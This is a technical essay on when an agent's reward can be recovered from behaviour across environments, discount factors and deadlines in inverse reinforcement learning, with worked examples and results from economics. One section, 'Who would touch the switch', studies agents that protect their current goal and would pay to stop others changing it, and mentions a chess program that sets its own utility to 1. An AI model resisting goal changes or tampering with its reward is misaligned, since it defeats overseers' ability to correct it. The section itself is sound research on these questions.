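Suppose a change to the values leaves both policies unchanged, and let v₁ and v₂ now stand for the changes. Then v₁ − v₂ = Tₐ(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) for every action a, where Tₐ is the transition matrix of a. The left side does not depend on the action, so all the matrices must map γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ to the same function. If the stack has rank |S| − 1, only a constant function has this property, so γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ is constant. Then v₁ − v₂ is constant as well, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, v₁ and v₂ must both be constant.

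In the house, staying keeps the agent in the same room and moving takes it to the other room. Subtracting the transition matrix for moving from the one for staying gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One row is the negative of the other, so the rank is 1, which is |S| − 1 for two rooms. Any two discount factors are enough.

Two discount factors are not enough in the house with the hall between the rooms. Here the actions differ only in the hall, so the stack has rank 1 but needs rank 2. The agent alternates between hall and rooms whatever it does, so the observer cannot compare the hall's reward with the rooms' at any discount factor. The observer who assumed a reward that depends only on the state also failed in this house. Rolland and colleagues explain that the two failures are connected, because the rank condition for two discount factors is the same condition under which one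 environment identifies a state-only reward, provided such a reward exists.

All this assumes that the observer knows both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) argues that this is unrealistic, and shows that with the wrong discount factors the set of rewards that fit may exclude the true one. Suppose the agent in the house likes being in the east room and the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer believes that the lower one is 0.7. The formula for the log-odds then gives v(east) = 0.616/0.2 = 3.08. The observer concludes that being in the east room is worth 3.08 to the agent and that it dislikes actions that end there, at −1.39 each. This reward reproduces both policies perfectly under the assumed discount factors, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data.

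### Passing the test by a small margin

Observers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors in the estimates can change the rank. Someone who estimates the probabilities for the same house twice, from separate records, will get slightly different numbers each time. The two sets of estimates will almost certainly pass the rank test as if they described two environments, although the second set adds no information.

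Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for a margin. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and a singular value of zero marks a direction that the matrix wipes out. The smallest one is always zero here, because of the added constant, so the quantity to watch is the second smallest, σ. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, in the sense that the difference stretches no vector by more than a factor ε. Their Theorem 8 guarantees that the true environments pass the test if

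σ > ε × √(2|A|) × max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions and σ comes from the estimated matrices. They also show that the number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows like 1/ε².

For the house with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, σ is about 0.33, and the condition allows errors up to about 0.18. In a different pair of environments, the discount factor is 0.9 in both, but the door sticks one time in ten in one of them. This pair also passes the rank test, but σ is only 0.007, so the observer needs transition probabilities accurate to about 0.004, which takes on the order of 2,000 times as much data.

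The policies are also estimates, and their errors grow in the same way. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their theorem depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.05 in the log-odds at the lower factor shifts v(east) by 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error shifts it by 5, which is more than enough to make an agent that likes the room look like one that dislikes it.

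*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. An agent gets 1 per step in one of two states and 0 in the other. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and a very slight effect, β, in the second. The pair passes the rank test for every β above zero. Yet if β is small, the reversed reward, which penalises the state the agent prefers, explains the first policy exactly and the second almost exactly, so an observer with finite data could easily infer it. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward falls short of the best possible total by about 4.81, on a scale where spending every step in the good state gives a total of 10.

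Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. In the picture of two planes, the rank test checks whether the planes meet only in the line of constants, while the angle measures how quickly they separate as one moves away from that line. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the angle is large enough, given the accuracy of the data, a reward that nearly explains both policies will also lead to nearly optimal behaviour under any other transition probabilities.

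### Choosing which environments to observe

Amin and Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments. They assumed that the agent is exactly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. Such an agent's behaviour reveals only which of two options is better, so two environments are far too few. But a small number is enough if the observer designs each one to be as informative as possible.

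Their procedure begins with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and builds one environment in which the agent can only stay where it is or cross to the partner state. The agent's choices show which state in each pair has the higher reward. Each round uses one environment and halves the number of candidates, so the observer finds the best of d states in about log₂ d rounds. A similar tournament finds the worst.

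The observer then offers gambles. In each remaining state, one action keeps the agent there for good. The other sends it to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α, where it then stays. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the agent gambles when 1 − α exceeds the reward of its present state. In the house with the attic under a red lamp, an agent that values the attic at 0.3 accepts the gamble at α = 0.5 and refuses it at α = 0.75, so the observer learns that v lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further environment halves this interval, again for all the states at once. Amin and Singh show that the number of environments needed to find every reward to within ε on this scale grows only as log(d/ε).

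Amin and Singh acknowledge that few observers can send an agent anywhere with any probability they choose. For cases where only some environments are available, they propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. To come within a small tolerance of the best guarantee any strategy can offer with n environments, the rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more than n. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the observer could only add walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When only a single maze was observed, the best of many variants of the usual methods still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

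The newest work on choosing environments, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), again assumes a soft-optimal agent, but the learner sees a limited number of recorded paths instead of full policies. The learner chooses environments from a fixed list of transition probabilities. It first goes through the whole list in turn, because it cannot tell which entries are informative until it has a rough idea of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment that would add the most information where its estimate is weakest. An environment is informative about a feature of the reward if changing that feature would strongly change the agent's policy there. By this definition, the house with γ = 0.5 is informative about v(east), because each unit of v(east) changes the log-odds by 0.4, while the house with γ = 0.89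 is barely informative, because the change is only 0.01.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the list's length. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to reach an equally good result. The guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the learner knows how noisy the agent is, and show that a wrong value adds an error proportional to the mistake.

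Some environments can narrow down the goal further than others, not just faster. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it to a learner. The paper compares two small grids that have the same two kinds of cell, and the same reward for each kind, but different layouts and exits. Every reward that fits all the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. A learner taught in the first grid can therefore act well in both, while one taught only in the second may fail in the first, however many demonstrations it has seen.

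Larian and colleagues also prove a more general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment lets the agent trade off features in a way the first does not, then some wrong reward remains consistent with unlimited feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. In practice, a handful of environments can be enough. For demonstrations in 6 × 6 grids, their teaching algorithm used an average of 4.3 layouts to convey every constraint on the reward that the full collection of training layouts could supply. This is a best case, because the teacher is never wrong and knows in advance what each layout would reveal, while an observer trying to discover the reward has to choose layouts without that knowledge.

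### A deadline as a series of environments

A known deadline can resolve the ambiguity within a single environment by the same subtraction. The agent's future differs with one step left and with two, so the observer can see several policies for the same reward in one house. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work when the outcome of every action is certain, and gave efficient tests for those conditions. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes. Their Theorem 4 requires that the agent be able to reach every state at the same late step, and that its possible plans divide its time among the states in enough different ways. The house meets both conditions with a deadline of only two steps, because the agent can either stay where it is or reach the other room in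 one step. The house with the hall fails at any deadline, because the agent can never choose between being in the hall and being in a room at a given step.

### The goal has to stay fixed

Every result in this section depends on the reward cancelling, which happens only if the reward is the same in both environments, or at every step before the deadline. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. A variable, here the environment, changes what the agent can do, and the observer assumes that it does not affect what the agent wants.

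Rolland and colleagues defend the assumption with examples from robotics, where researchers routinely vary friction or an object's mass in a simulator, and from finance, where the market changes while an investor's preferences may not. A slippery floor plausibly leaves a robot's destination unchanged, but the assumption is more doubtful for other interventions. For example, bricking up the door between the attic and the west room might also make the west room dark, and an agent that went there for the light would then want something else.

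Cao and colleagues motivate the search for rewards with a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People adjust their decision rules when a policy changes their circumstances, so rules estimated from past behaviour are a poor guide to what they will do under a new policy. A forecaster should instead identify people's goals and predict their new behaviour from those. The argument needs the same restriction, because knowing people's past goals doesn't help if the policy changes those too.

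The data can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward stays the same across environments. In the house, if the reward stays the same, the difference between the log-odds of going east from the west room and from the east room must be the same at every discount factor. If an agent is equally likely to go east from either room at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5, then its reward has changed or the behavioural model is wrong.

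But many changes of goal pass this check. Suppose an agent gets 1.39 for each action that ends in the east room when γ = 0.9, but only 0.77 when γ = 0.5, and otherwise doesn't care which room it is in. It then goes east with probability 0.80 at γ = 0.9 and 0.68 at γ = 0.5. An observer who assumes the reward is fixed will find exactly one that fits, up to a constant. That reward gives 1.54 for each step spent in the east room and nothing for the actions. The rank test cannot detect this change of goal, because it uses only the transition probabilities and the discount factors.

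The lamp raises the same difficulty directly. If it is red in one environment and blue in the other, every equation still contains the difference between the red and blue rewards after subtraction. There are as many of these differences as equations, so the equations have a solution for any pair of policies and any choice of v₁ and v₂.

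## What stays undetermined when the goal varies with context

Combining environments works only if the reward is the same in all of them. A goal that depends on a lamp's colour can meet this condition if the colour counts as part of the state. The house then has four states (red-west, red-east, blue-west and blue-east), and the goal map becomes one reward function over them. Hallak and colleagues advised against describing the state this way for learning, but it lets an observer apply the rank test to the whole goal map.

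### A bonus that never changes a choice

Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The simplest case is a lamp that keeps its colour for a whole episode. They show in Corollary 6 that when the state contains such a variable, the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts, meaning agents that pursue the shared reward, each in its own environment. This holds even if the variable influences everything else in the state and behaves differently in each environment.

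The house example shows why, and all its calculations are again derivations. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 on every step under a red lamp, whichever room it is in and whatever it does. If the lamp never changes, the bonus raises the value of both red states by 10 when γ is 0.9 and by 2 when γ is 0.5, and the blue states keep their values. If the lamp takes a random colour at each step and γ is 0.9, both red states gain 5.5 and both blue states gain 4.5. In all three environments, the two rooms gain equally under a given colour, so the bonus favours no action and the policy stays the same. The same argument holds for any bonus that depends only on the colour.

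Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the corresponding result for an agent that is still learning. Their example is a controller for a mobile phone network whose reward falls with the number of users who have too little bandwidth. That number depends heavily on where customers are and what they do, which the controller cannot affect. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and the rest, the value function splits in the same way, and any policy that is optimal for the rest is optimal for the whole. Discarding the exogenous part can therefore speed up learning without loss of optimality. The same theorem means that an observer cannot infer the exogenous part of the reward from optimal behaviour.

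The same holds for rewards built from known features. Larian and colleagues found that we can learn only about the trade-offs an environment offers. All paths that start under a red lamp have the same number of steps with the lamp red, so the weight on "the lamp is red" doesn't affect how they compare.

### The missing dimension

Two discount factors were enough to identify the reward in the house without a lamp. With the lamp included, the test uses this matrix, which subtracts the transition probabilities for moving from those for staying:

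| Present state | red-west | red-east | blue-west | blue-east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red-west | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| red-east | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue-west | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| blue-east | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The second row is the negative of the first, and the fourth is the negative of the third, so the rank is 2. With four states, identifying the goal up to a constant requires rank 3. The matrix maps to zero every function that has one value in both red states and one value, possibly different, in both blue states. These functions include the overall constant, which is harmless and can never be recovered. The missing dimension is the difference between the red value and the blue value. An observer can therefore learn how much the agent prefers west to east under red, and east to west under blue, but not whether it is better off under red or under blue.

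In the house, two discount factors leave only these constants undetermined. But Corollary 6 gives only a minimum, and the actual ambiguity can be much larger. Rolland and colleagues also examined a model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states, combining 20 levels of capital with 20 of productivity. Two environments that differed only in how strongly productivity fluctuates gave a rank of 552, where 799 was needed. That leaves 248 free numbers, of which the constants for the productivity levels account for only 20.

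Such constants may be meaningful even though no choice depends on them. Rubinstein and Salant, two economists writing about revealed preference, treat preferences as mental attitudes that can exist where there is no actual choice, such as preferring one season to another. Someone who dresses sensibly all year may still much prefer summer, although you couldn't tell from their clothes. The constants also matter to anyone who sets the lamp on the agent's behalf.

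### Counting the free numbers

If there are 10 contexts, each with the same 100 states and 4 actions, the goal map of a soft-optimal agent that cannot affect the context consists of 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 numbers. If the observer sees each context in only one environment, the policies provide 3 independent numbers per state and context, or 3,000 in all, which leaves 1,000 undetermined, one for each state in each context. If the observer sees each context in two environments that pass the rank test for that context, only 10 numbers remain undetermined, one constant per context, and one of those 10 is the harmless overall constant.

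| Policies observed | Contexts | Environments per context | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 2,000 |

The last two rows require the same amount of observation. Observing a familiar context in a second environment removes 99 free numbers, whereas observing a new context in a single environment adds 100.

This is easy to miss when each context comes with its own dynamics. An older patient may respond differently to the drug and also need a different blood pressure, so ten patients can look like ten environments even though the doctor's goal changes too. In the house, suppose γ is 0.9 whenever the lamp is red and 0.5 whenever it is blue, and the agent goes west with probability 0.80 under red and east with probability 0.68 under blue. The two explanations from the house without a lamp fit again. The agent could be getting a reward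 of 1.54 per step for being in the correct room, or a reward of 1.39 under red and 0.77 under blue for actions that end there. Because the lamp changes with the discount factor, the observer can no longer reject the second explanation by assuming a fixed reward, and would need another assumption, such as that the blue goal mirrors the red one.

### How strongly the agent cares

The constants concern how good a context is overall. If the agent is exactly optimal and the lamp stays the same throughout an episode, we also can't tell from its behaviour how much it cares about reaching its target in one context compared with another. Multiplying all red rewards by 10 leaves the best action in every red state unchanged, in every environment, and the blue states never enter the calculation. The agent could therefore care far more about reaching the west room under red than the east room under blue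 without acting any differently.

Noisy behaviour helps us compare the strength of preferences across contexts only if the noise level, λ, is comparable across them. Suppose γ is 0.9 under both colours, the reward depends only on the room, and the agent goes west with probability 0.80 under red and east with probability 0.95 under blue. If λ is 1 under both colours, the preferred room is worth 1.54 more per step than the other under red and 3.27 more under blue. But if λ is 1 under red and 0.47 under blue, the preferred room is worth 1.54 more per step in both cases, and the agent follows its preference more often under blue only because it is more precise there.

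A soft-optimal policy depends only on differences between Q values divided by λ. If λ may differ between contexts, the observer can multiply λ and all the rewards in one context by the same number without changing the policy. Changes in noise or beliefs between contexts can also look like a change of goal.

If the lamp can change by itself during an episode, an observer can compare the strengths of the red and blue goals, even for an exactly optimal agent. Suppose the west room gives a reward of w under red, the east room gives a reward of u under blue, and the reward is otherwise zero. A red lamp stays red at the next step with probability 0.7. The agent can reach either room from either room, but must choose its next room before it sees the next colour. Under a red lamp, it therefore goes west if 0.7w is greater than 0.3u and east if it is smaller. If it goes east, the blue goal matters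 to it more than 7/3 times as much as the red one. The observer can determine the ratio as precisely as desired by varying the probability. The constants remain hidden because the agent still cannot influence the colour.

### Giving the agent a switch

If each room also has a switch that changes the lamp's colour and takes one step to use, the colour is no longer exogenous. Subtracting the transition probabilities for using the switch from those for staying adds rows such as (1, 0, −1, 0), which compare red-west with blue-west. Only a function with the same value in all four states now gives zero on every row, so the rank rises to 3. Two discount factors then identify the reward for all four states and all three actions, up to a single constant.

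Suppose the agent behaves exactly optimally, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Under each colour, the preferred room gives 1 more reward per step than the other, and blue adds a further reward b per step, which may be negative. The agent in the east room under a red lamp can walk west, for a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, or turn the lamp blue and stay where it is, for 9 + 9b. Its choice shows whether b is positive or negative, which no amount of observation could show without the switch.

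An agent already in the west room under red needs a larger incentive. Staying gives 10. Turning the lamp blue and then walking east gives 1 + 0.9b + 8.1(1 + b) = 9.1 + 9b, which is better only if b is above 0.1.

A switch also makes behaviour depend on constants that an observer has fixed by convention. The econometricians' convention of giving one action zero reward in every state, for example, fixes the constant for each colour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such assumptions far from innocuous, because the resulting model can fit behaviour perfectly and still predict wrongly when the environment changes. If the convention amounts to b = 0 but the true value is 0.5, the model predicts that the agent in the west room will leave the lamp red, when in fact it will turn the lamp blue and walk east.

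### One preference or two goals

The analysis so far treats the agent as having a single preference over lamp and room together. The lamp's colour is then a condition within the agent's goal, as rain is for someone who wants an umbrella if it rains. Alternatively, the agent under a red lamp simply wants to be in the west room, and a blue lamp replaces that goal with another. The two readings describe the same behaviour as long as the agent cannot change the lamp's colour.

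Economists have had to make this distinction in models of choice. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. An example is a picture of a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue, which changes which holiday somebody books. In many of their models, each frame triggers its own ordering of the options, and the person picks the available option that ranks highest. This is a goal map that assigns orderings instead of rewards.

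Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who has to find a man for a particular woman. The best choice depends on the woman, but she is not a frame, because matching the same man to two different women gives two different outcomes. The matchmaker has one preference over couples. They acknowledge that the example also fits their formalism, but exclude it on grounds of interpretation.

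A similar equivalence appears in the theory of artificial agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses a proposal by Dewey in which an agent has a pool of utility functions and weights each by its probability given the history so far. The weighted sum is itself a function of the history, so one fixed utility function can replace the pool. By this construction, an agent that gives full weight to "west" under red and to "east" under blue has a single fixed goal.

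The case for a single preference is strongest when the context changes what the outcome is like for the agent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, include hunger in this category and would describe a meal by what the person eats in each state of hunger. But they warn that if every feature of the situation became part of the options, each option would occur in only one decision problem, and choices would offer little guidance. A goal map in which every episode is its own context fails for the same reason. Few people would say that a beach holiday seen beside a picture of a casino table is a different thing for a traveller to value than the same holiday seen without one.

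To tell the two kinds of condition apart, they suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the colour means the same whoever chooses. The time at which a person chooses does not carry over, because it refers to the chooser. They call conditions of this second kind ancillary. In the house, the question is whether the lamp would matter to an agent that somebody else had placed in a room. It would if the agent uses the light to read by. If the lamp only affects which way the agent turns, it is ancillary.

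Bernheim and Rangel count one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By this standard, neither room in the house is better. When a person's choices differ between ancillary conditions, Bernheim and Rangel do not try to decide which choices to follow. Dalton and Ghosal object, in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, that a frame can affect a person's welfare even if the person has to take it as given when choosing.

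Letting the agent choose the lamp's colour does not necessarily settle which colour it prefers. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice between choice situations is itself a choice situation with its own conditions. Here, the lamp is already one colour or the other when the agent uses the switch. If the agent keeps a red lamp red and a blue lamp blue, its choices still conflict.

### Who would touch the switch

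The two readings nevertheless predict different behaviour. If a new lamp colour means a new goal, the agent's behaviour depends on how it evaluates a future in which it will have a different goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this in a model where every action also selects the agent's goal for the next step. They conclude that the ability to change goals is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and evaluates the future by its present goal.

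An agent of this kind protects its current goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that judges by its present utility function will not choose to change it. This agrees with Omohundro's earlier argument that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. The 2011 proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for the right value function, every optimal policy essentially leaves the goal unchanged, so the result does not depend on how the agent breaks ties.

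In the house, such an agent in the west room under red expects 10 if it stays. If the lamp turns blue, it gets 1 now and 1 at the next step, a discounted total of 1.9. Its later self then moves to the east room, where every step is worth 0 under the red goal. The agent will therefore leave the switch alone, and would give up as much as 8.1 to stop somebody else from using it. Under blue, it would give up just as much to keep the lamp blue.

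An agent that evaluates the future by whatever goal it will have at the time behaves quite differently, because it has a reason to adopt an easy goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. In the house, such an agent counts 1 for every step it spends in the right room for the lamp's current colour. An agent with the single preference over lamp and room with b = 0 counts steps in exactly the same way, so no experiment with the lamp can distinguish the two agents.

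The table compares these agents when γ is 0.9. The last column gives the loss an agent in the west room expects if somebody else turns the lamp from red to blue.

| Agent | In the west room under red | In the east room under red | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference, b = 0.5 | turns the lamp blue, then walks east | turns the lamp blue | 0 |
| One preference, b = 0.05 | stays | turns the lamp blue | 0.45 |
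| One preference, b = 0 | stays | walks west or turns the lamp blue | 0.9 |
| Replaced goal, judged by the present goal | stays | walks west | 8.1 |
| Replaced goal, change not foreseen | stays or turns the lamp blue | walks west | 0 |

The constants become comparable only on the first reading, in which the agent has a single preference. If the agent instead judges everything by its present goal, the constants don't affect its choices, even when the switch is in reach. Under red, it applies the red goal to all possible futures, including those with a blue lamp, so a constant added to the red goal raises the value of them all equally. The rank of 3 therefore means that an observer can recover the constants if the agent has a single preference, but it is no evidence that the agent has one.

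A longer walk makes a better test. In this version, the rooms are five steps apart, each has a switch, and the corridor gives the same reward as the wrong room. An agent with one preference and b = 0 that is in the wrong room will use the switch, for a total of 9, because walking would give only 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9. It would walk west under red only if it valued a red lamp at least 0.34 per step more than a blue one, and east under blue only if it valued a blue lamp at least 0.34 per step more than a red one. These conditions cannot both hold, so it uses the switch under at least one colour, even if it cares more about one colour's target than the other's. An agent that judges by its present goal, and foresees what the switch would do, walks the corridor under both colours.

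An observer who sees the agent walk under both lamp colours can still explain this with a single preference by adding a dislike of using the switch. For a five-step corridor, the dislike must amount to a penalty of at least 3.1. A penalty of 9 would be enough for a corridor of any length, and is nearly as much as the agent could get by staying in the right room forever. Such a dislike is implausible, but the agent's walking doesn't rule it out. In any single environment, some reward over lamp, room and action fits whatever the agent does. A theorem by Cao and colleagues guarantees this for any policy that gives every action some probability.

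## Predicting behaviour without recovering the goal

An observer who cannot recover an agent's reward may still be able to predict what the agent will do. If the agent gets a bonus for every step under a red lamp but can't change the lamp, the bonus doesn't affect its behaviour, so overlooking it leads to no wrong predictions. Whether the data determine the reward is therefore a separate question from whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour in a new environment.

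### When a third environment would add nothing

Rolland and colleagues worked out when such predictions are possible for soft-optimal agents. They define two observed environments as generalising to a third if every reward that fits both observed policies leads to the right policy in the third. Their Theorem 11 states that this happens exactly when observing the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward further. Such an observation can rule out some of the remaining candidate rewards if and only if those rewards lead to different policies there.

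The useful part is that the observer can check this without watching the agent in the third environment. Write M₁₂ for the matrix of the rank test with two environments and M₁₂₃ for the one with three. The condition is

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|.

The third environment adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. If the rank also rises by |S|, the new equations are just enough to determine those values. If it rises by more, the extra equations narrow the set of possible rewards.

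The house with a lamp that never changes colour has four states. (The calculations on the house are again derivations.) Two discount factors give a rank of 6 where identification needs 7, because the constants for red and blue stay free. Adding a third discount factor gives a rank of 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, the same as before, so the observer can predict the agent's behaviour there. If each room also has a switch that was disconnected in the first two environments but works in the third, the rank rises to 11, and 11 − 4 = 7. The agent's behaviour then depends on whether it prefers a red or a blue lamp, which the observer doesn't know.

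If the environments differ only in their discount factors, behaviour in two of them is enough to predict behaviour at every other discount factor whenever one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if their order doesn't affect where the agent ends up. A "stay" action that always works commutes with every other action. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the house with the hall, the actions do not commute, but behaviour at two discount factors is still enough to predict behaviour at any third, because how the hall compares with the rooms, which remains unknown, never affects a choice.

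### Wind and productivity

Rolland and colleagues tested the theorem on a windy grid with 400 states, each a combination of a square and a wind direction. At every step the agent moves one square in a direction it chooses and one more with the wind, and then a new wind direction is drawn at random. Each expert acted under a different distribution of winds. Because the wind is exogenous, no number of experts identifies the reward, and experts beyond the fourth added nothing. Still, a policy trained on the recovered reward matched the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced.

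They conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions. A derivation for four directions on 100 squares supports this by counting the free numbers. If the experts share a discount factor and no expert's wind distribution is a weighted combination of the others', one expert leaves 400 numbers free, two leave 301, three leave 202 and four leave 103. A fifth expert doesn't reduce the count further, because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of the first four experts' distributions.

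The last 103 numbers are a potential for each square and a bonus for each wind direction, minus one because both include the overall constant. They do not affect the agent's behaviour under any wind distribution. The agent feels the current wind before it moves, so it knows which square it will reach, and the distribution only affects what the wind does afterwards. However, potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was built for, so the same four experts would not be enough to predict behaviour at a different discount factor.

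The firm-investment model gave a similar result. The two observed environments had productivity shocks with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and left 248 numbers free. Rolland and colleagues then tested a third environment with a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times the higher value. It passed, so none of the 248 numbers affects how the firm invests there. This is encouraging for forecasts under more turbulent conditions, although it is a single case in which only the volatility changed.

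### Rewards that depend on where the agent ends up

A result from Skalse and colleagues seems to contradict all this. Suppose an observer learns a reward under one set of transition probabilities and uses it under another. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the learned reward can fit the original behaviour perfectly, yet for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, its average under the new probabilities can be any number.

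Suppose an attempt at the sticking door is worth nothing to the agent, whether it gets through or not, and the door sticks one time in ten. A reward of −25 for getting through and 225 for getting stuck fits the same behaviour, because it also averages zero per attempt: 0.9 × (−25) + 0.1 × 225 = 0. If the door later sticks half the time, this reward averages 100 per attempt, so an observer who relied on it would expect the agent to keep trying the door, even though attempts are still worth nothing to the agent. The old behaviour also doesn't constrain the reward for outcomes that were not possible before, such as reaching the attic through a door that now opens onto it.

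The two results differ in what they let the reward depend on. Rolland and colleagues let it depend only on the state and the action, so an attempt at the door has the same reward however often the door sticks. This rules out redistribution but not potential shaping. A single environment is therefore still seldom enough to predict behaviour under new dynamics, though shaping leaves far less ambiguity than redistribution does.

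Theorem 4.2 also concerns data from one set of dynamics. Suppose the observer has seen the agent with a door that sticks one time in ten and with one that sticks three times in ten, at the same discount factor. A redistribution that adds x for getting through and y for getting stuck must then satisfy both 0.9x + 0.1y = 0 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0, so x and y must be zero. Only potential shaping remains ambiguous, and it doesn't change behaviour while the discount factor stays the same. The observer can therefore predict what the agent will do with a door that sticks half the time, even though the agent's reward depends on the next state. (This is also a derivation.) To cover every possible change in the probabilities, the observer needs at least as many sets of dynamics as an action has outcomes, and the data still can't cover outcomes that never occurred.

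### What one environment is enough to predict

Economists forecast behaviour under untried policies, and call such a forecast a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for choices in one environment to determine a counterfactual when they do not determine the payoffs, the economists' term for rewards. Only some counterfactuals meet these conditions. The table shows the answers to four questions under each of the three readings of the blue-lamp agent, which goes east with probability 0.8.

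| v(east) | Chance of going east if every action that ends west pays 1 more | Chance of moving from west to east if the reward for that move doubles | Gain from going east for good over staying west, γ = 0.9 | The same gain at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 13.86 | 2.77 |
| 1.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 13.86 | 1.54 |
| −20 | 0.60 | above 0.999 | 13.86 | 18.77 |

The first question adds a known amount to some rewards. The readings differ by the same potential shaping before and after the addition, so they give the same answer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, among linear changes to the reward, an observer can be sure of predicting the response under any transition probabilities only for known additions, a common rescaling of all rewards, and the addition of a common constant.

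The effect of doubling one reward depends on how large the reward was, so this change is not on that list. With v(east) at 0 or 1.54, the reward for the move is negative, and doubling it makes the move less attractive. With v(east) = −20, doubling raises the reward from 17.78 to 35.55, and the agent starts shuttling between the rooms to collect it repeatedly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. If an economist sets the firms' fixed costs to zero, the model can only match the data with inflated entry costs and scrap values. A subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs then appears to make repeated entry and exit profitable.

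They also compared two models of how American farmers use land. One set some switching costs to zero, and the other estimated them from land prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But the models predicted different responses, some in opposite directions, to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a tax on fertiliser.

An observer can predict how a soft-optimal agent will respond to losing an action, provided everything else stays the same. If bricking up the door between the attic and the west room only removes the actions that led through it, the agent's behaviour in the original house is enough to predict its response. This differs from the exactly optimal case, where the response depended on the attic's unknown reward v and so could not be predicted.

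Without recovering the goal, predictions of behaviour under new transition probabilities are usually unreliable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour in one environment predicts behaviour in another only if a certain matrix is the same in both. The matrix describes how the reward for each action would have to change to offset a change in the reward for a reference action. This condition is Theorem 11 with a single observed environment (a derivation), since it requires that exactly the same changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged in both environments. A wrong convention for the reference action therefore biases such forecasts, as the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) also warns. The forecast can still succeed if the economist knows enough about the form of the payoffs. For example, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the response to a change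 in market volatility is predictable when market conditions enter the payoffs only through a part that the data identify.

The last two columns of the table compare plans instead of predicting choices. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an observer can use the logarithm of the agent's own policy as a stand-in for the reward. The expected total of any policy under this stand-in differs from the true total by the same constant, so the differences between policies are correct. In the house, the stand-in is the reading with v(east) = 0. All three readings agree that an agent in the west room gains 13.86 by going east for good, because the plans start in the same place and discounting shrinks the potential at the end to nothing. At γ = 0.5 the readings disagree, and van der Laan and colleagues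 caution that the method generally fails if the discount factor or the dynamics change.

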